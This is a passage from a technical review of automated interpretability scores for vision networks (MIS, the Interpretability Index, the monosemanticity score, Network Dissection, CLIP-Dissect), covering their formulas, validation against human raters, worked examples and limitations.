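All these checks used answers that people had already given. Zimmermann and colleagues also ran a test in which they computed the scores before recruiting raters. They selected units that nobody had yet judged, taking the 42 with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest from both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The highest-scoring units had an average MIS of 0.99 in both networks, while the lowest-scoring units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50.

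Then 236 crowd workers did the matching task on these units. Their accuracy was highest on the units scored as easiest and lowest on those scored as hardest. Accuracy on the 96 randomly chosen units per network from IMI fell in between, and the differences were statistically significant. The human averages were also close to the machine's, though this is partly because α was fitted to human data.

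The correlation between MIS and HIS on the new answers was 0.85 (Pearson) and 0.81 (Spearman). The Pearson value is above the ceiling estimated for IMI because extreme units vary more than random ones, and a wider spread raises both the correlation and the ceiling.

We find this the most convincing part of the validation, because the researchers could not have tuned the score to answers that did not exist yet, and because the result concerns individual units rather than model averages. However, it covers only the extremes. A comparison between a layer that averages 0.89 and a dictionary that averages 0.92 falls in the middle of the scale, where the evidence is the correlation of 0.80.

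The hardest ResNet-50 units have an average MIS of 0.59, close to the 60.0 per cent that people scored on ResNet-50 when Colin and colleagues gave them uninformative strong references. A score of about 0.6 may therefore be what a unit gets when its strong references are uninformative to people.

### Scores for 835 networks

Because the score doesn't require human raters, Zimmermann and colleagues could examine all units instead of a sample. They scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, almost all of them from timm, a public library of pretrained vision models. All the networks were trained on ImageNet, at least in the final stage of training. The researchers left out each network's first and last layers, and any unit whose activation barely varied over the training images. At the 2023 study's cost of about 16 dollars per unit, rating these units with people would have cost more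 than a billion dollars.

The averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet had the highest, which fits its reputation among interpretability researchers as unusually easy to interpret. It also scored highest of the nine IMI networks in a repeat of the survey with less extreme queries, from the 2nd and 98th percentiles.

The differences between networks come mostly from their worst units. In every network, the top 5 per cent of units score about 0.95 or higher, but the lowest scores vary much more. Zimmermann and colleagues looked closely at 15 networks and found that most had a single peak of scores with a tail towards lower values. The networks with the widest spread had an additional cluster just above 0.5, so many of their units are close to uninterpretable by this measure. The four most extreme cases were three sizes of ResMLP and one GMixer, which use fully connected layers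 instead of convolutions.

Colin and colleagues connect the tail to superposition and object to comparing models by their individual neurons, because the amount of superposition varies from model to model. They cite their earlier work on convolutional networks, in which this variation hid differences between models. On this view, a low average could mean that a network's features are hard to understand, or that they are clear but spread over many channels. The survey cannot tell these explanations apart because it scored only channels and neurons.

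### Accuracy and interpretability

Networks that classify ImageNet more accurately tend to have lower scores. The text of the 2024 paper gives the correlation as −0.5 (Pearson) and −0.55 (Spearman), but the accompanying chart shows −0.54 and −0.59. The 2023 study found no visible relation, but it included only nine networks.

At this strength, accuracy accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation between networks. The correlation also doesn't show that accuracy costs interpretability, since accurate networks are often newer designs that differ in many other ways. Zimmermann and colleagues list the networks that no other network beats on both measures at once. A few of them show how small the sacrifice can be:

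| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.15% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 81.22% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small (a vision transformer) | 85.72% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 (convolution and attention) | 88.06% | 0.864 |

Moving from GoogLeNet to this version of ResNet-50 gains 12 points of accuracy and loses 0.007 of MIS. (Two other entries in the list, 0.985 and 0.39, lie far outside the range of averages and are probably misprints.)

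### Layer type, depth and width

Fully connected layers score highest, followed by convolutional layers, batch normalisation layers (which rescale each channel) and layer normalisation layers (which are common in transformers). The differences are small but statistically significant. They complicate the ranking of whole networks, because a network's average score depends partly on which kinds of layer it contains.

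Deeper layers tend to score higher, but the score does not rise steadily. The average starts high, falls over roughly the first fifth of the network, climbs through most of the rest and drops again in the last tenth. Layers that are wide compared with others in the same network also score higher, as one would expect if wide layers have less need for superposition.

Most of the correlations that Zimmermann and colleagues highlight for these trends use grouped data. They sorted layers into 30 groups by depth, or five by width, and correlated the group averages. Their appendix also has the correlations without grouping, which are much weaker:

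| Relation with MIS (Pearson) | Group averages | Ungrouped |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, convolutional and fully connected layers | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Depth, batch normalisation layers | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Width, convolutional and fully connected layers | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Width, batch normalisation layers | 0.41 | 0.06 |

The grouped values describe the average trend well, but they don't show how much depth or width matters for a particular layer. When the layers are not grouped, width accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation among convolutional and fully connected layers. Width also tends to increase with depth in convolutional networks, which the paper mentions as a possible confounder. The researchers take the result as a hint that widening layers could make a network more interpretable, but we think the hint is weak until someone varies width and keeps everything else fixed.

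### How the score changes during training

Zimmermann and colleagues also tracked one ResNet-50 through 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The average MIS was above chance before training, jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, and then declined for the rest of training while accuracy rose. Most of the first-epoch increase came from later layers, and early layers did not improve during that epoch.

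Scores may drop because the network first learns simple detectors for things like colours and basic shapes, then replaces them with more complex features that are harder to recognise. Detecting blue, for instance, is useful because blue slightly raises the chance that an image shows a fish. The researchers looked at the top images of several units whose scores had dropped sharply, and the images fitted this explanation. It is still a hypothesis based on one network.

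The experiment keeps the architecture and dataset the same throughout, which avoids one problem of the survey. It also shows that a high MIS does not indicate a good representation, since the ResNet-50 got its best score after one epoch, when it was still a poor classifier.

### Later criticism

We know of no independent study that repeats the human validation of the MIS. That validation covers only channels and neurons, although the MIS can be calculated for any direction in activation space. Recent work suggests that its agreement with people may not carry over to SAE features. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used a user study to validate a score based on automatically generated explanations, and compared established interpretability metrics for vision SAEs with that score. The metrics correlated neither with the score nor with each other.

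The choice of similarity model may also affect the Machine Interpretability Score. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that a related measure, the MonoSemanticity score, depends strongly on the network that supplies the image vectors. Encoders whose vectors all point in roughly the same direction inflated the score because they make any two images appear similar.

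The MIS is partly protected against this because it uses the gap *D* between similarities, which stays the same if an encoder adds the same amount to every similarity. But such an encoder may also squeeze the similarities into a narrower range, which shrinks *D* and pulls scores towards 0.5. Anyone who replaces DreamSim therefore needs to refit α before comparing scores.

### Training networks to score well

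The idea of optimising for interpretability is older than the MIS. When Zimmermann and colleagues released IMI in 2023, they suggested that a model that predicts human scores could help train more interpretable networks. The abstract of the 2024 paper opens with the remark that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize".

As far as we know, nobody has published a network trained directly on the MIS. Standard training needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, but the MIS depends on which images rank highest for a unit, and that ranking changes in jumps. Zimmermann and colleagues call for a differentiable approximation of the score.

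They also warn against relying on an automated metric. No such metric will match human judgment completely, so optimising for it could produce networks that score very well but whose workings remain obscure. They consider this a safety risk if people mistake a high MIS for proof that a network is transparent and trustworthy.

Each unit's score depends only on images from the two ends of its activation range. A network under pressure to score well could therefore respond to tidy sets of images at the extremes and carry the information it needs in moderate activations, which the score ignores. It could also rely on simple colour detectors like those that probably raised the ResNet-50's score in its first epoch. Researchers who select among many dictionaries by their MIS apply a milder form of the same pressure, even if they never train on the score.

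## Scores based on how alike a unit's strongest images are

A simpler family of scores omits the weak images and the two-way choice. A program collects the images that activate a unit strongly and computes their average pairwise similarity. A unit that fires for parrots scores high, and a unit that fires for both mobile phones and rulers scores low. Without weak images, elimination can't raise a unit's score, and there is no constant like α to fit. But unlike the matching task, these scores have no right answer to check against. They measure whether the images look alike, not whether that likeness would help anyone predict the unit's response to a new image.

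### The Interpretability Index

Klindt and colleagues proposed the Interpretability Index (II) in 2023. For a unit *u*, the program takes the five images $x_1,\dots,x_5$ with the highest activations and averages the similarity over all ten pairs:

$$\mathrm{II}(u)=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\mathrm{sim}(x_j,x_k),\qquad M=5.$$

(The printed formula divides by *M* and seems to pair each image with itself as well. This changes the scale but not the order of the units.)

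The researchers tried three measures of similarity between two images: how close their average colours are, LPIPS, and whether they have the same class label (1 if they do, 0 if they don't). Colour and LPIPS measure distance, so the researchers flipped the sign to give closer matches higher scores. The published LPIPS scores are therefore small negative numbers. Their scale is arbitrary, so they can rank units within one experiment but have no meaning on their own.

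To check LPIPS against human judgments, Klindt and colleagues had a program use it to do the matching task on the trials that human raters had already answered. The program compared each query with the nine strong references, not the weak ones, and chose the query with the single closest match. The researchers then measured how well the program's choices agreed with the human choices on ResNet-50, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

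The AUC reached 0.71 at best, and only in the first two of the network's four blocks of layers. Klindt and colleagues call this a good first proxy with room for improvement. The result tests LPIPS rather than the index, because nobody correlated a unit's II with the share of raters who answered correctly for that unit. Because agreement was poor in later layers, the researchers restricted their other network analyses to the first block. However, they ran those analyses on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, while the human answers concerned ImageNet photographs and a network trained on them.

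Klindt and colleagues preferred to score units with the index rather than with the program's accuracy on the task, because accuracy was often at its ceiling, which made units hard to tell apart, and because accuracy takes more computation. The best-match rule probably contributes to the ceiling. If a unit fires for cats and cars, the program needs only one similar cat among the nine references to match a cat query, so it can get every trial right. The index averages over all pairs, so it drops for such a unit.

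Two further checks support the index indirectly. In one, the researchers moved in steps through activation space from one K-means cluster centre to another and scored the images closest to each point. The index was high at both centres and fell strongly in between, as expected for artificial mixtures of the two. The other check drew on Sharkey and colleagues, who had used synthetic data with known features to measure how well sparse autoencoders recover those features at different sparsity penalties. Klindt and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on real activations, and the index varied with the penalty in much the same way as recovery had in the synthetic data. This similarity is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a high index identifies a true feature.

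### The monosemanticity score

Five images are a small sample, and no fixed number suits every unit, since some units respond to a handful of images and others to thousands. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, therefore use the whole probe set and weight each image by its activation. They first rescale a unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

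$$\tilde a_n=\frac{a_n-\min a}{\max a-\min a}.$$

An image encoder turns every image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of the vectors for images *n* and *m*. The monosemanticity score (MS) is the average similarity over all pairs, with each pair weighted by the product of its two activations:

$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}.$$

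Suppose that a unit responds to just three images in a probe set, two parrots with rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8 and a ruler with 0.1. The other images have activations of 0, so they add nothing to either sum. The parrots have a similarity of 0.7 to each other and 0 to the ruler. The parrot pair has a weight of 0.8, and the two pairs that include the ruler have weights of 0.1 and 0.08. The score is 0.56 divided by 0.98, or 0.57. The ruler lowers the score only a little because its low activation gives its pairs small weights.

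This version of the formula is the one to implement. The April 2025 preprint of the same paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With that formula, a unit fully active on 500 of 50,000 images and inactive on the rest could not score above 0.0001, yet both versions of the paper report scores of up to 1.00.

A probe set of 50,000 images has about 1.25 billion pairs. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* avoids a separate table of weights for every unit by rewriting the sum as a quadratic form. If the image vectors $e_n$ have length one, the score simplifies to

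$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\bigl\lVert\sum_n\tilde a_n e_n\bigr\rVert^2-\sum_n\tilde a_n^2}{\bigl(\sum_n\tilde a_n\bigr)^2-\sum_n\tilde a_n^2},$$

which needs only one pass through the images. It also gives a simpler reading of the score. For a unit that is active on many images, the subtracted terms hardly matter, and the MS is almost exactly the squared length of the weighted average image vector. The average is long if the active images' vectors point the same way and short if they point in many directions.

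### The encoder and the uniform level

Pach and colleagues scored units only from vision transformers, mostly CLIP's image encoder. For their main results, they used DINOv2 as the encoder to compare images. Because DINOv2 learned from images without text, it provides a more independent check on CLIP's units than another version of CLIP would.

The choice of encoder greatly changes the scores. The preprint's appendix has scores for the same units with DINOv2 and with a smaller CLIP model as the encoder. In one SAE on CLIP's last layer, the units average 0.19 with DINOv2 and 0.61 with CLIP.

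Most of this difference comes from how similar unrelated images are under each encoder. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the score to models of places on Earth, points out that a unit with the same activation on every image scores the average similarity of the whole probe set, which it calls the uniform level. CLIP's own neurons average 0.0135 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with CLIP, and they vary so little that these values are probably close to the uniform levels. If so, the SAE covers 18 per cent of the distance from the uniform level to a perfect score with DINOv2 and 25 per cent with CLIP, a much smaller difference than that between 0.19 and 0.61. An MS is therefore hard to interpret without its encoder and uniform level.

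A unit can score at the uniform level even if its strongest images are all of one thing. Rescaling sets only the single lowest activation to 0, so if a unit's activations spread evenly around a middle value, an ordinary image gets a weight of about a half. The probe set has tens of thousands of ordinary images, so pairs of them outweigh the pairs of strong images. A low MS can therefore mean either that a unit mixes several concepts or that it is always somewhat active.

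### What the crowd workers judged

Pach and colleagues compared the score with people's judgments by asking 1,000 questions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each question showed two grids of 16 photographs, the top images of two units, and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three workers answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. The 71 participants earned two cents an answer. The researchers drew the units at random from CLIP's last layer, from two SAEs trained on it and from an SAE on SigLIP, then balanced the pairs so that small and large differences in MS were both well represented.

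The majority chose the unit with the higher MS in 82.8 per cent of cases, if all differences between 0 and 0.9 are equally common. Agreement depended heavily on the size of the difference:

| Difference in MS (DINOv2) | Pairs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% |

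With 126 pairs, 56 per cent is hard to distinguish from chance. Scores in the study's SAEs have a standard deviation of a little under 0.2, so two randomly chosen units typically differ by about 0.2 or less. For such pairs, agreement is closer to two in three than to 82.8 per cent. The scores of CLIP's own neurons typically differ by only a few ten-thousandths, so the study provides no evidence that the score can rank them.

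The choice of encoder made little difference here. With CLIP instead of DINOv2, agreement on the same groups of pairs was 60 per cent in the lowest group and 100 per cent in the highest. But CLIP's scale is compressed, so a given difference in score is more meaningful. When the researchers grouped the pairs by the difference in their CLIP scores, agreement was already 81 per cent for differences of 0.1 to 0.2.

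Workers in the study judged which grid looked more alike, which is what the score computes, so their agreement validates DINOv2 only as a measure of visual similarity. They did not have to predict an activation or say what a unit responds to. Human evidence for the Machine Interpretability Score is stronger in this respect, because the network's activations determined which answers were correct. Workers also saw only the top 16 images, while the score includes weaker ones, so the study does not test the score's main difference from the Interpretability Index.

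### Variants from 2026

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* removes the outside encoder. Its Tversky Monosemanticity Score treats a dictionary direction as "on" for an image if its activation exceeds that direction's average on the training data. Every image then has a set of directions that are on, and two images are similar if their sets overlap. For sets *A* and *B*, the Tversky index is

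$$\mathrm{TI}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cap B|+\alpha|A\setminus B|+\beta|B\setminus A|},$$

where α and β set the cost of features that only one image has. A direction's score is the average index over pairs of images that turn it on, or 0 if there are no such images.

Comparing images by the dictionary directions they share removes the distortion from encoders that rate all images as similar, but it uses the dictionary to score its own directions. If a poor dictionary mixes cats and cars in many of its directions, cat and car images will share those directions and count as similar, which they would not with an outside encoder. Each mixed direction will then get a good score.

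The Earth study also uses a geographic version of the MS, in which the similarity of two places falls with the distance between them and does not depend on pictures. In a control experiment, an SAE with a frozen decoder reached much of the trained SAE's score, and the study attributes a large part of the scores to the sparse code itself. Part of a high MS on images may therefore also reflect how rarely a unit fires rather than how good its learned direction is.

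Apart from the rescaling step, the MS also changes smoothly with the activations, so it can be used directly as a training target, unlike the Machine Interpretability Score. *MonoLoss* (2026) builds a training objective on it, arguing that the usual SAE losses encourage single-concept units only indirectly. If a dictionary was trained to raise the score, a high MS is not independent evidence that people can understand its directions.

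### AutoPsych and the odd one out

In *AutoPsych*, Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) again use a task with a right answer, but still without weak references. Their odd-one-out test (O3) uses a perceptual similarity model such as DreamSim or LPIPS to measure how consistent a unit's top images are. A second test, xO3, measures how diverse a whole set of units is, to estimate how many distinct concepts they cover. The researchers stress that neither test needs written descriptions, so both can handle features that are hard to put into words.

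AutoPsych is a poster abstract from the Vision Sciences Society's meeting on 18 May 2026. The abstract gives no results, no comparison with human answers and no detailed procedure, and a full paper does not seem to have appeared. In a typical odd-one-out task, the program would receive several of the unit's top images and an intruder, then pick the image least like the rest.

The diversity test addresses a gap, because a dictionary with a thousand copies of one excellent cat unit would have a very high average on every score described so far. Pach and colleagues looked for such copies by comparing the top 16 images of 12,288 units in one SAE. Only about 16,000 of some 75 million pairs shared any image, and only 20 pairs shared more than half of their combined images. But ImageNet has over a thousand training photographs for most classes, so two cat units could easily have no top image in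 common. A test based on how alike the images are could catch such duplicates.

### One unit for cats and cars

An invented unit shows how the three scores differ. As in the earlier example for the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), two images of the same concept have a similarity of 0.70, while a cat and a car, or two miscellaneous images, have a similarity of 0.30. The probe set contains several hundred images of cats, the same number of cars, and tens of thousands of other images. All three scores use the same similarities to keep the comparison simple.

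| The unit responds to | II | MS | MIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Cats and cars equally | 0.50 on average | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Cats fully, cars half as strongly | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Cats fully, everything else around half as strongly | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

In the second row, the II depends on luck. Three images of one concept and two of the other give 0.46, and a four-to-one split gives 0.54. There is a one-in-sixteen chance that all five images show the same concept, and the score is then 0.70, which looks perfect. If similarity is measured by class labels, a three-to-two split scores 0.4 and five images of cats score 1.

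The monosemanticity score (MS) does better in the third row. Cats fill all the top places, so the II and the MIS leave out the cars, while the MS includes them because it also uses weaker responses. The fourth row shows the drawback of using those responses. The rescaled activations of the other images vary around a half, with only the lowest at 0, so the MS of a unit that clearly prefers cats drops to the uniform level.

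An odd-one-out test would probably detect the equal mixture. Suppose the test shows two of the unit's top images and one intruder, which has a similarity of 0.25 to each of them. If the top images are both cats or both cars, the intruder is obvious. If they are a cat and a car, they are almost as unlike each other as they are unlike the intruder, so the program would be close to guessing among three images. Since half of the pairs are mixed, accuracy would be about 67 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent for the cat unit.

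Like the MIS, the II and the MS cannot distinguish this mixture from a single varied concept, such as that of the earlier chair unit. Grouping the strong images before comparing them would separate the two cases, unless the chairs also fall into distinct groups.

### Where resemblance and meaning part

The scores underrate abstract features the most. A unit for mirror symmetry might have butterflies, playing cards and cathedral fronts as its top images. An encoder that is mainly sensitive to objects would give these images embeddings hardly more alike than those of random photographs, so the unit would score about as low as one that responds to nothing in particular. A person might need a minute to see the connection, but could then predict the unit's responses well.

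The score also puts broad concepts at a disadvantage. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE, whose dictionary consists of nested groups, on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist. They matched the five group sizes to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset. The average MS rose from 0.06 in the first and smallest group to 0.24 in the last, which the researchers attributed to more specialised units in the later groups. A unit for "bird" is as legitimate as one for a single family of birds, but its score is lower because its images vary more. The highest-scoring units in their largest dictionaries reached 1.00, which requires almost identical image vectors. A unit that fires for two near-duplicate photographs would get that score even if it revealed little about the network.

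Small details cause a similar problem in convolutional networks. A channel for wheels may respond to the wheels in photographs of a street, a pram and a tractor, but an encoder would rate the whole photographs as dissimilar. Comparing crops around the strongest response in each photograph would help.

The score of a unit that responds to a colour depends heavily on the similarity measure. Oranges, traffic cones and tigers share little except their colour, so a unit for the colour orange would score high on a colour-based II, close to 0 with class labels and probably low with DINOv2. Only the colour-based score would match how easy the unit is to understand. LPIPS also seems to be quite sensitive to colour. When Klindt and colleagues used LPIPS distances to arrange top images from CIFAR-10 on a two-dimensional map, colour strongly influenced the layout, and object class influenced it less.

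The opposite error occurs when images share a property unrelated to the unit, like the blue sky behind the feather unit's birds. If the top images for a wing unit show aeroplanes against blue sky, colour, LPIPS and class labels may all produce high scores, and the sky contributes to the colour and LPIPS scores.

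## How machines name what a unit responds to

Unlike the scores covered so far, labelling methods describe in words what a unit responds to. Most of them also score how well the words fit, but that score doesn't necessarily measure how interpretable the unit is.

### Network Dissection and its labelled pixels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each channel as if it outlined one concept in an image. To test this, they needed images in which people had already outlined concepts, so they merged several existing datasets into Broden, which covers 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images and most other labels to individual pixels. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

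The program runs every Broden image through the network. For channel *k*, it finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5 per cent of the channel's values exceed, counting every position in every image. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and keeps the pixels above the threshold. These pixels form a mask, $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the human outline of concept *c* in image *x*, the score is the intersection over union (IoU):

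$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

Suppose a channel's masks cover 1,000 pixels, the dogs cover 2,000, and 600 pixels belong to both. The union is 2,400 pixels, so the IoU is 600/2,400, or 0.25. These totals include only images that have labels of the same category as the concept, because the source datasets don't all label the same things. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the channel's label, and the channel counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

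That cutoff is low. Two masks of equal size reach it when they share just under 8 per cent of each mask's area. If the concept covers ten times as many pixels as the channel's mask, 42 per cent of the channel's mask has to lie on the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank.

The fixed mask size also puts common concepts at a disadvantage. Every pixel in Broden has a colour label, and a channel's mask always covers about 0.5 per cent of all pixels. If black fills an eighth of all pixels, a channel that fires only on black can have an IoU of at most 0.005 / 0.125 = 0.04, so it would fail the test.

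The concept list is a more serious limit. A channel that responds to something Broden doesn't contain scores badly, however clear its meaning, and adding a concept requires people to outline it in many images. Later versions only partly relaxed this limit. One from 2020 replaced the human outlines with the output of a segmentation model, which can still outline only the concepts in its own training data. Compositional Explanations, also from 2020, searches for logical combinations of Broden's concepts.

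For a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count unique detectors, the number of different concepts that at least one channel detects. Ten dog detectors count once, but widening the layer can raise the count. When the researchers tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, from 256 to 768 channels, many more detectors appeared. A further increase to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few new concepts.

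The number of unique detectors can rank networks differently from the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, but GoogLeNet had the highest average MIS of the 835 networks in the 2024 survey. These results need not conflict, because the detector count covers concepts in a single layer, while the average MIS covers units throughout the network.

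The two measures also seem to develop differently during training. In an AlexNet trained to recognise places, detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, roughly one pass through the data. In the ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues tracked, MIS peaked after one pass and then declined. These are different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that units early in training are predictable without detecting objects.

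### CLIP-Dissect and its word list

CLIP makes the outlines unnecessary because it can estimate how well any word fits any image. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to label units, given the network, a probe set of *N* unlabeled images, and a list of *M* concepts. By default, the list is the 20,000 most common English words, and users can change it by editing a text file.

The method has three steps:

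1. CLIP turns every image and every word into a vector. The dot product of image *i* and word *m* goes into row *i* and column *m* of a matrix *P*, which has *N* rows and *M* columns.
2. The program runs the images through the network and records the unit's average activation for each one. This gives the unit's activation vector *q*, which has *N* entries.
3. A matching function compares *q* with each column of *P*, and the word with the best match becomes the label.

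Cosine similarity between *q* and a column of *P*, an obvious matching function, works badly. Oikarinen and Weng think this is because it gives too much weight to images that don't activate the unit strongly. Almost all images in a large probe set are like this, and small differences among them can outweigh the few images that show what the unit detects.

Their preferred function is soft weighted pointwise mutual information, or SoftWPMI. It first turns each row of *P* into probabilities, as if CLIP had to choose one word from the list for the image:

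$$p(t_m\mid x_i)=\frac{e^{aP_{i,m}}}{\sum_{j}e^{aP_{i,j}}},\qquad a=10.$$

Each image also has a weight $w_i$, the assumed probability that it belongs among the unit's true examples. The weight falls in a straight line from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. The score of a word is then

$$S(t_m)=\sum_i \log\bigl(1-w_i+w_i\,p(t_m\mid x_i)\bigr)-\lambda\log p(t_m),\qquad \lambda=1.$$

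The sum is high if the word fits the images that activate the unit strongly. An image with a weight of 0 contributes log 1, which is 0, so only the top 100 images affect the sum. The last term lowers the score of words that fit everything. The program estimates $p(t_m)$ by averaging the same product of image terms over every unit in the layer.

The "soft" part is the $1-w_i$ inside the logarithm. In ordinary WPMI, every chosen image has a weight of 1, so the right word can score very low if CLIP gives it a probability near zero for a single odd image. With a weight of 0.97, that image's term can't fall below log 0.03, which limits its effect on the score.

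Oikarinen and Weng compared the functions on the output units of a ResNet-50, where the class name is the right answer. The word list was the 1,000 class names, and the table gives the share of units that received exactly the right one:

| Matching function | ImageNet validation images as probe set | Average over four probe sets |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 15.9% | 10.4% |
| Rank reordering | 89.8% | 68.4% |
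| WPMI | 87.0% | 61.2% |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 76.8% |

Rank reordering checks whether the images rank in the same order for the unit and for the word. The researchers chose some of the settings by their results on these same output units, so the smaller gaps are somewhat less reliable, but cosine similarity is too far behind for that choice to explain the difference.

### Four images and three words

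A small invented example shows how the two functions can disagree. A unit responds to stripes, but like many channels it also has some activation on everything else. The table gives its activation for four images and CLIP's dot products with three words:

| Image | Activation | "stripes" | "animal" | "picture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Striped shirt | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
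| Horse | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Bowl of soup | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Cosine similarity gives 0.963 for "stripes", 0.932 for "animal" and 0.988 for "picture". The useless word "picture" scores highest because the activations are fairly even and the values in its column are all equal.

For SoftWPMI, let the two strongest images, the zebra and the shirt, have weights of 0.998 and 0.97, and let the others have weights of 0. The first formula gives "stripes" a probability of 0.42 for the zebra and 0.52 for the shirt. Applying the weights turns these into 0.424 and 0.536, and their product is 0.227. The products for "animal" and "picture" are 0.054 and 0.086.

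The discount requires at least one other unit. Suppose the layer has a second unit, whose strongest images are the soup and then the horse. Its products are 0.020 for "stripes", 0.117 for "animal" and 0.220 for "picture". The average product for "stripes" across the two units is 0.123, so the first unit's score for "stripes" is log(0.227/0.123), or 0.61. Its scores for "animal" and "picture" are −0.46 and −0.58, so it gets the right label, "stripes".

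### Every unit gets a label

If someone deletes "stripes" from the list, the program still returns a word, because the third step always takes the highest-scoring word available. The probabilities now divide between the two remaining words, and the program returns "animal", which scores 0.06 against 0.02 for "picture". Oikarinen and Weng show a first-layer channel in ResNet-152 that received the label "music", although neither human annotators nor a competing method could find a clear concept for it.

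Wrong labels often name something that accompanies the real feature. In the same network, the method gave the label "underwater" to a channel that probably detects blue and "zebra" to one that probably detects stripes. It missed a channel that responds to white backgrounds. The method averages the response over the image and never uses its location, which contributes to such errors.

Surprisingly, relying on CLIP also lets the method name some concepts that don't appear in the probe images. When the probe set was CIFAR-100, whose small photographs include no dogs or birds, the method named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. A heron unit's strongest images in that set might be dolphins, but they are slightly more heron-like than the strongest images of other units, and the discount makes this small difference affect the choice of name.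 A person who looked only at the top images would probably have written "dolphin".

The method is also fast. It labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes on one graphics processor, while Network Dissection took over four hours.

### Which units count as labelled

Every unit gets a word, so researchers use the score to decide which words to keep. Oikarinen and Weng based their cutoff on human ratings of the labels, from 0 (does not fit) to 1 (fits). They chose 0.16, the lowest score at which the labels above it had an average rating of 0.75. By that standard, 77.8 per cent of the units in ResNet-50 are interpretable, as are 69.7 per cent in a ResNet-18 trained on places. The labels below the cutoff still had an average rating of 0.53, so many of the discarded labels were partly or wholly right.

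When λ is 1, the score is the logarithm of a ratio, which makes the cutoff easier to interpret. A score of 0.16 means that the product for the word is about 1.17 times the average across the layer's units.

The score also depends on the images and the word list, so 0.16 is not a universal constant. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, therefore used a different rule when they labelled the units of four vision transformers, with ResNet-50 for comparison. In each layer, they kept the units that scored above that layer's own average. Each transformer has 12 layers of 768 units, and the results were very uniform:

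| Network | Average threshold | Units kept per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 0.17 | 317 of 768 |
| DINOv2 | 0.21 | 323 of 768 |
| CLIP | 0.17 | 309 of 768 |
| MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images) | 0.17 | 331 of 768 |

The uniformity comes from the rule, which keeps the units that score above their layer's average. In any layer some units do, usually a little under half. The rule would probably keep a similar number from a layer of random directions. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that it hides real differences in how many units are interpretable, and that DINOv2 would have had more concepts under a fixed threshold.

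The choice of rule changes the result for the convolutional network too. Both studies labelled five layers of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with the same word list. The fixed cutoff keeps 78 per cent of the units, and the layer averages keep 42 per cent. The percentage of a network's units that "have a label" therefore means little without the threshold.

Dorszewski and colleagues wanted to know what kinds of concept each layer contains, and layer averages suit that question. Early transformer layers mostly had colours and textures, and later ones had objects, animals and plants, as in convolutional networks. Each early layer also had fewer than 100 different labels, about half as many as each of the last layers, mainly because labels were repeated. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, for example, 19 units were labelled "green". The researchers report that the pattern of categories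 stays the same with a fixed threshold.

### MILAN and the preference for specific descriptions

One word is often not enough to describe what a channel responds to. A channel that responds to grass only where animals stand on it needs a phrase, and no list can contain every useful phrase. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which writes its own descriptions instead of choosing them from a list.

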